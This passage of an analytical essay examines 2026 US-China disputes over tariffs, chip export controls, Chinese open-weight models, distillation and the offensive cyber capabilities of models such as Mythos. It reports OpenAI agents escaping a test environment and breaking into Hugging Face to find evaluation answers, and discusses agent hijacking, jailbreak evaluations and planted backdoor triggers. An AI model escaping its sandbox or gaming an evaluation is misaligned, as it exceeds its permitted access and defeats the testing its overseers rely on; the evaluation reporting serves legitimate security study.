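Rare earths remained a problem. China had paused the October controls but kept a licensing system for the earlier ones, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) had announced after Busan that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. Almost a year later the White House was still working towards "ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", which implies they had not yet done so.

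### Where tariffs stood after Shenzhen

Little had changed by the time the leaders met again. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion candid and constructive but did not say whether it had led to any agreement. The $30 billion cuts were still not final. Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low, according to AsiaOne's *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). Beijing held that the tariff cuts had to come first, which is understandable because Chinese importers have less reason to buy American corn while it carries an extra tariff.

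Reports differ on what the Shenzhen meeting achieved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) said that the leaders agreed to maintain the truce that expires in January. China's official statements contain no extension beyond 10 January, and Ng, writing on the evening of the meeting, gives the same expiry date. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026), published the next day, reported no tariff changes. The leaders may well have told each other they wanted the truce to continue, but they didn't set a new date. Some reports also refer to a $60 billion tariff deal, which is the $30 billion arrangement counted once for each side.

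After Shenzhen, the two countries' truce had seven weeks left, and they had agreed on tariff cuts but not made them. China still charged an extra 10 per cent on American goods and had suspended a further 24 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026). The 24 per cent is the part of China's first round of retaliation, in April 2025, that remains suspended. If the truce lapsed, China could bring it back almost at once.

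Trade is far ahead of AI when measured by agreements. The 2026 results on AI were mainly a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. But governments sign what they can agree on, which may not be what matters most to them. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chips, and that both sides might want to start there. The product lists fit this explanation well, since they include goods such as footballs, which neither government thinks will decide the balance of power.

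### The controls on AI chips

The AI dispute has no equivalent of the truce and is conducted mainly through export controls. An American company that wants to sell an advanced chip to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's best chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Separate controls restrict the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

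The Commerce Department mainly judges whether a chip is too powerful by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. Since 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more has generally needed a licence for China. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to stay below that threshold. On 8-bit numbers, the H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second and scores about 2,370, while the H200 performs about 1,980 trillion and scores about 15,800.

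Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a large concession, since the chip scores more than three times the limit and almost seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, a threshold well below the scores of Nvidia's newest chips.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200, presumably because orders for Nvidia's chips take business from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. According to Huld, sales were still on hold in late May until China settled its import rules. For several months, then, Washington was willing to sell a powerful chip and Beijing was hesitant to let companies buy it, which complicates the usual picture of America withholding chips that China wants. The Chinese government seems to have decided to accept some shortage of computing power in order to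 build up its own industry.

Washington changed direction again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance. Ng also describes new friction over chip restrictions as the background to the talks. China had proposed its own export curbs on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology. By contrast, neither country had raised its tariffs just before a leaders' meeting that year. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new chip limits and the unfinished tariff deal to test the détente.

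The editorial treats chips mainly as the rivalry's starting point, but the gap between the two countries is still widest in hardware. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026.

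China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the obstacle. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. These weaknesses are what one would expect if the controls on chips and chipmaking machines were having an effect, although Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without the controls.

The 7 per cent figure compares only two sites, so it does not measure the whole gap between the two countries. Chinese companies spread their computing over many data centres, and some rent American chips in other countries. They have also done well with less computing power. DeepSeek lags by an estimated eight months, a much smaller gap than 7 per cent might suggest.

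The most likely explanation is that computing power matters more for some purposes than for others. A company with limited computing power can still train one very good model, particularly if it is efficient or learns from a rival's outputs. It will find it much harder to run that model for hundreds of millions of people, or to run thousands of experiments at once to develop the next one. The parts of the contest that the editorial considers new, such as getting models into products around the world, require computing power on this scale, so hardware still matters even though the contest has spread beyond it.

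### Which dispute costs more

The cost of tariffs is easier to estimate than the cost of the AI dispute. A 10 per cent tariff on everything Americans bought from China in 2024 would have raised about $44 billion, most of it from American importers and their customers. The real figure is lower because people buy less when prices rise. American imports from China fell by about 30 per cent in 2025, to a little over $300 billion.

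This hurt many Chinese exporters, but China as a whole coped surprisingly well. It sold more to other countries, and its overall trade surplus reached a record of more than $1 trillion in 2025. A factory that loses an American customer for its lamps can look for one in Brazil or Indonesia.

A Chinese AI company that loses access to Nvidia has fewer alternatives, and Huawei can't yet supply enough chips. Nobody can confidently estimate the harm to China. If AI matters as much to economic and military power as both governments believe, a few years with much less computing power could do more harm than any tariff the two countries have tried. If AI matters less, or if Huawei catches up quickly, the controls will have helped Huawei at the United States' expense.

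The United States is more vulnerable to losing rare earths than to losing chip sales. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 when Washington began requiring licences for the H20, but the country can easily absorb that loss. Carmakers, arms manufacturers and electronics companies all need rare earths, and building mines and refineries elsewhere takes years. When China cut supplies in 2025, factories stopped within weeks.

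China therefore probably loses most from the AI dispute, and America from the trade dispute. Someone in Beijing could reasonably agree with the editorial, while an American official worried about magnets could reasonably disagree.

### Chips and rare earths tie the disputes together

A more basic objection to ranking the two disputes is that the governments don't keep them apart. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) reported that in Busan, China paused its rare-earth controls in exchange for what Beijing described as an American agreement to roll back an expansion of restrictions on Chinese companies. Those restrictions were export controls, which belong to the technology dispute, yet the trade truce covered them.

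China's October 2025 controls on rare earths were partly about AI. Under them, China would have reviewed case by case any exports meant for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. Beijing was using its strength in minerals to counter America's strength in chips.

The diplomatic arrangements also link the two disputes. The Commerce Ministry's statement places the new AI dialogue inside the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the tariff talks. The arrangement that expires on 10 January suspends non-tariff measures as well as tariffs, so the same deadline applies to both.

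The same negotiators handle trade and AI, which affects the editorial's advice as well as its opening claim. The Standard wrote as if the two governments could move on from trade to the more important subject, but Beijing can ask for looser chip controls in return for an AI agreement, and Washington can ask for rare earths. Singer's refusal to trade chip controls for safety commitments is partly meant to prevent this kind of bargain. It would be difficult to keep to, because the two governments already traded export controls for rare earths in Busan.

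## Whether Washington should restrict Chinese open-weight models

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy from the United States. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration also considered limits on the Chinese models that American companies download, usually for free. The editorial described the dispute over these limits as an "expanding rift" between national security hawks and the technology industry.

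Officials disagreed with one another about banning Chinese open-weight models, and so did technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from models whose weights they keep private, and some people in Silicon Valley and Washington suspected them of wanting the government to remove cheap competitors.

### The measures Washington considered

Parts of the administration had wanted restrictions since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on anonymous sources, described four ideas from that year:

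- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber director's office would publish an advisory about the laboratories, to discourage American companies from using their models.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for any breach.
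- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains to write rules against Chinese open-weight models.

Entity List designations probably wouldn't cut off American access to the models, although one of Axios' sources thought they effectively would. Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans still download its GLM models, because the list restricts what they send to a company, not what they download from a public website. The executive order might have had more effect. Nobody can guarantee that a large AI model is secure, so a cautious cloud company would probably have stopped offering Chinese ones.

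Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four ideas. By July 2026 some of them had left, including Sriram Krishnan, and the hawks had gained influence. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the idea of restrictions. The company planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

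The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated restrictions for several weeks with Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After an industry outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive instead. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi's September visit.

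The editorial's claim that officials were pushing to "restrict or ban the enterprise adoption" of Chinese models had a sound basis, although the editorial didn't give one. It also doesn't mention the retreat, which the Times reported in the same month.

Washington could also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Another of Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" approach that relied on procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American users. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He described creating "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the big cloud companies stop serving the models and startups turn to "sketchier providers".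 A bank's lawyers might reject a Chinese model because of a few official warnings, and the bank would have no rule to challenge in court.

### How much Americans use the models, and why

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American use of Chinese models. In their joint report of 20 November, they found that American companies already use the models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor. O'Brien (2026) had reported in April, in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, that Anysphere had acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model.

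Use of these models is hard to measure. Download counts are public, but a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, and an automated testing system may download the same file every hour. Services that pass requests to many models can count the tokens each one processes, but they can't count use on companies' own servers. Surveys depend on managers knowing what is inside the software they buy. The editorial's description of Qwen and GLM as "deeply embedded" in programmers' work is consistent with what the committees found, but their general finding doesn't show how much work depends on either family.

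The main attraction of Chinese models is price. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says companies choose them because they are cheap and easy to fine-tune, or train further on a company's own examples. DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis.

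American models are still better at difficult programming. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked models to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), passed about 42 per cent of the hidden tests, against 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The gap was narrower on a more familiar set of bug-fixing tasks, where GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent.

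These results qualify the editorial's argument that a ban would make programmers less productive. Programmers would still have the best tools, but they would pay more for simpler work that a cheap model can do nearly as well. Companies that have never used a Chinese model might pay more too. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, said Chinese models "apply some price pressure" on the whole market (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

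### Why it matters who runs the model

The risks of using a Chinese model depend on where it runs, but the editorial lists hidden weaknesses and telemetry among the hawks' worries as if every user faced both.

| How a company uses the model | Who receives its data | What the Chinese developer can change later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the developer's own app or online service | The developer | Anything |
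| Through an American cloud company | The cloud company | Nothing in the cloud company's copy |
| On its own servers | Nobody else | Nothing in that copy |
| Inside another company's product | The product's maker and its host | Depends on how the maker runs the model |

Downloaded weights send nothing back to China by themselves, because a file of weights can't open an internet connection. The telemetry objection is therefore a weak reason to ban a Chinese model from an American company's servers, though it is a good reason not to put confidential data into a Chinese chatbot that runs the same model.

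Two qualifications apply. First, weights need other software to run, and that software can have flaws. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used Hugging Face program that could let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code on a computer. Second, a model used as an agent with access to a company's email and the web can send data out, and an attacker may be able to make it do so.

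In an evaluation published in 2025, CAISI tested how easily this happens with DeepSeek's models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, and the agent obeys it as though its user had written it. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model agrees to it. DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

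GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks had more success, but GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. A rule that treated DeepSeek's older models and GLM-5.2 alike because both are Chinese would ignore a difference that matters a great deal to their users.

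Hidden behaviour is a harder problem because it comes with the weights wherever they run. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears and sound code otherwise. Inspecting the model's hundreds of billions of weights won't reveal the phrase, and testers are unlikely to guess it. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect such differences. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers the model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but reports no search for planted triggers. The model's good results on hijacking therefore provide little evidence about whether it has been sabotaged.

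Nobody can rule out a hidden trigger in a model, but the harm it could do depends on how the model is used. A trigger in a model that writes code for a power company could do far more damage than one in a model that sorts restaurant reviews. This supports keeping Chinese models away from weapons, critical infrastructure and sensitive government systems, but not banning them from low-risk uses.

### Dependence on a rival's technology

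The committee chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Congress was warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove than antennas, since a company can rename a model, adapt it and put it inside a product without telling the customer where it came from.

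They also think China is deliberately encouraging this dependence. Researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving support from state funds and subsidised computing. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Bresnick is more concerned about losing updates. Chinese officials may be considering whether to stop foreigners from using the most advanced models, and a company that had built its software around them "could wake up one day" without new versions. But it could keep using the version it had already downloaded, so it would have more time to switch than a company that lost access to a subscription model.

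American companies can also lose access to American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators later complained that such unpredictability pushes customers towards Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that it contributed but thought price was still the main reason customers chose them.

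A tested replacement model protects a company against action by either government. The United States had few good open-weight replacements in the summer, but more are appearing. Reflection AI, an American startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in October.

### The industry letter and the interests behind it

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open-weight models. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

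The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, prevent customers from getting locked into one provider, and help defenders find and fix security flaws. They admit that developers can't recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The word "China" doesn't appear in the letter. The signatories defend open weights in general and leave readers to apply the argument to Kimi and Qwen, which was probably a sensible political choice.

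Dario Amodei responded on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would not address his main concerns. He was most worried that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a model could be trained in secret and given only to the army, and stopping American companies from downloading other Chinese models would not prevent that. His second worry was misuse by criminals and terrorists, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

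Instead of a ban, Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

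David Sacks had already accused the closed laboratories of acting out of self-interest. He wrote on 19 July that they were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. According to Kahn (2026), he said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that license drivers and register cars.

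Some reporting supports Sacks' charge. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models. But both reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI signed the letter. Amodei denies wanting to ban open weights, but he openly supports chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

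Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models, and some of its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so cheaper models reduce its costs. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may mainly have feared a government that decides which models a company can offer. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

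He may be right about the motives, but they don't settle the argument. Amodei's best point against a ban is that it would restrain law-abiding American companies but not attackers. That point is valid even though his company competes with the Chinese developers.

### Defenders, attackers and the Hugging Face breach

In July Hugging Face provided the best evidence for the claim that defenders need open weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, its staff had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

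The American company's team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model made by a firm on the Entity List, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen passwords and other attack data inside the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the attackers were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their evaluation.

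Hugging Face's experience is awkward for supporters of a ban, but it depended partly on circumstances. The company needed a capable model that it could run itself and that wouldn't refuse. It used a Chinese one when GLM-5.2 was, in CAISI's judgement, probably the most capable open-weight model. A good American open-weight model would have worked equally well, and a commercial model with special access for verified defenders might have too. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to choose and check a model before they need one.

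Sacks also cited a case in which Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models had refused to work on. This evidence is weaker because it comes from one developer's account, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted.

A model that analyses attacks without refusing can usually help carry them out. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model earned about 21 per cent of the available points, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but none of the ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit.

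CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3 together (CAISI 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

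The gap seems to have narrowed quickly. The House committees cite an American developer's September report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. They add that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

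This is the most worrying evidence about Chinese open-weight models, but it does little to support a ban on American use. An American law on what DoorDash may download would not have affected the attacker in South Korea. Testing before release could help, but only if Chinese developers took part, as Amodei acknowledged.

Moonshot itself has since removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October.

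Removing such material is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. A user who has the weights can train away a refusal fairly easily, but to restore a skill the model never learned, they have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. Moonshot could no longer correct the copies people had made once it published the weights on 4 November, so training was its last real chance to limit misuse.

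### Distillation

Distillation has become Washington's main complaint against the Chinese developers themselves. The method is common and often legitimate, but American companies object when a competitor uses it on their models without permission, because the competitor gets much of the benefit of expensive research by asking a model a huge number of questions.

Kratsios first accused mainly Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo of 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that he promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them build defences. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared finding distillation requests among legitimate ones to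 "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a much more detailed accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The companies allegedly spread requests across many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

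China's Commerce Ministry had already accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" in July, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). The day after the advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times.

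The ministry has a point about double standards, because authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. But the ministry defended the technique itself, while the agencies objected mainly to its scale and to companies hiding their use of it behind thousands of accounts. Companies would have less reason to hide it if they thought they were doing nothing wrong.

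Even if every allegation is true, a ban on American use would be a poor remedy. A startup that downloads free weights pays the Chinese developer nothing, so the ban would cost the developer little. The developer's engineers could also keep querying Claude and ChatGPT. Sanctions would be more direct, and the American companies can also make their models harder to copy.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic in October stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that had helped them extract the model's step-by-step reasoning. The company also introduced a system for detecting bulk copying and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic said these measures had reduced the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, but had also lost it some revenue and inconvenienced legitimate customers.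 It asked other American companies to do the same, since a copier who can't use Claude may move to a less protected model.

### What Washington has done since

By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and American companies could still use Chinese models. Congress was focusing on federal purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. If it passed, a company like Anysphere might have to replace the Moonshot model in a product before selling that product to the government.

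The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would go further for the Defense Department. Section 1651 covers models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and any model substantially derived from them. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee.

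The clause on derived models is meant to stop contractors from renaming Qwen and selling it as something else. It will be difficult to enforce because a contractor may not know that a supplier fine-tuned a Chinese model two years earlier. The clause also covers distillation, which leaves even fewer traces than fine-tuning.

The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported on 24 October that a ban on DeepSeek in government agencies might also influence software firms and cloud providers. Dean Ball had predicted something similar, although a company that sells to the government at least has a clear rule to follow.

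The House committees' recommendations in November began with building an American alternative and finding out which models American organisations are running. Both make sense even to someone who opposes a ban. A company can't judge whether a hidden weakness in a model matters until it knows where it is using the model, and it won't give up a cheap model without a comparable replacement.

The strongest measure Washington adopted targeted computing power. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown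 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American companies can keep using the versions of Moonshot's Kimi models they have already downloaded, but they may wait longer for the next one.

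## Whether American AI models are a cyber threat to China

Washington's worries about Chinese models mostly concern the Americans who choose to use them. Beijing worries that an American model such as Mythos could help someone break into a Chinese power company that has never used it. The Standard presented this as more than a worry, writing that Chinese cybersecurity authorities had assessed that American AI systems "are being integrated into offensive cyber operations" against China's critical infrastructure, a term that usually covers systems such as power grids, banks and telephone networks.

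Some evidence from Western newspapers suggests that an American agency has used Mythos for hacking. But the Chinese authorities don't seem to have made this accusation publicly, either before the editorial or in the month after it.

### What Chinese officials had said

The editorial's most likely source is Bloomberg's report of 4 August. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces the report's opening, in which anonymous people describe the fears of unnamed officials in Beijing. Nothing in it suggests that these officials worked in cybersecurity or thought an attack had taken place.

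A formal assessment would normally come from the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), which publishes reports on foreign hacking; CNCERT, which coordinates the national response to cyber incidents; or the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. None of them seems to have published one before 11 August, although a notice in Chinese could have gone unnoticed abroad.

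These bodies are usually willing to accuse the United States. In October 2025 the ministry said the NSA had broken into China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, in a campaign that began in 2022. If the ministry had similar evidence about Mythos and wanted people to know, it could have published that too.

The public comments that did appear were about what Mythos might do. In April, 马's *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*, in the state-run Global Times, reported that the industry saw the model as a "double-edged sword", good at finding flaws but likely to make attacks much easier in the wrong hands. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, according to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026). Zhou had a commercial interest in the matter, as 360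 announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos on 24 June, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The strongest official statement came on 13 September, a month after the editorial, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Chen described six dangers from AI and put the threat to political security first, ahead of hacking. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, noted that he gave no example of an attack. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, found no allegation that anyone had used either model against China.

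Chen runs the agency most likely to know about such an attack, and he was writing to warn people about this danger. He may have held something back, since Xi was due in Washington eleven days later. Even so, his article supports a weaker claim than the editorial's. Chinese authorities feared that American AI would make attacks on China easier, but they had not publicly said it was already being used in one.

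### What American agencies were doing with Mythos

The better evidence for the editorial's claim is American and British. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, but its sources didn't know how the agency was using it. Most other organisations with access were using it to search their own systems for weaknesses, and the NSA could have been doing the same.

On 4 June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to help adapt the model. A person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot, a technology news site, said it was unclear whether the agency had used the model in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic didn't comment.

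President Trump had also acknowledged American hacking of China in general. When reporters asked after the May summit whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, he said he had, and that Xi had talked about attacks the United States had carried out. CSIS called his remarks unprecedented, since American presidents rarely discuss their country's cyber operations.

The editorial may therefore have been partly right about what Americans were doing, even if it attributed the finding to the wrong people. Its reference to "critical infrastructure" is harder to support. The NSA's main job is to collect intelligence, and breaking into a network to read messages is different from breaking in to switch off the electricity. The two can look alike to the victim at first, because a spy and a saboteur may use the same way in. Nothing published by August showed that Mythos had helped anyone spy on or sabotage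 a Chinese power grid or bank.

### What Mythos can do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, even though automated tools had tested the faulty code five million times. WM (2026) recounts both cases in *AI 找洞、人類補洞*, a post on a Taiwanese technology forum.

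Developers have an interest in making their models sound powerful, so outside tests are more useful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

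Real attacks usually require many such steps in a row. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery in places like power stations. It is the closer match to the editorial's fear about infrastructure. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. AISI then received a newer version and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

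| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Early Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The rise from three to six could be partly luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt.

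Other tests suggest Mythos improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, published reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. The curl developers had already used several AI tools on it.

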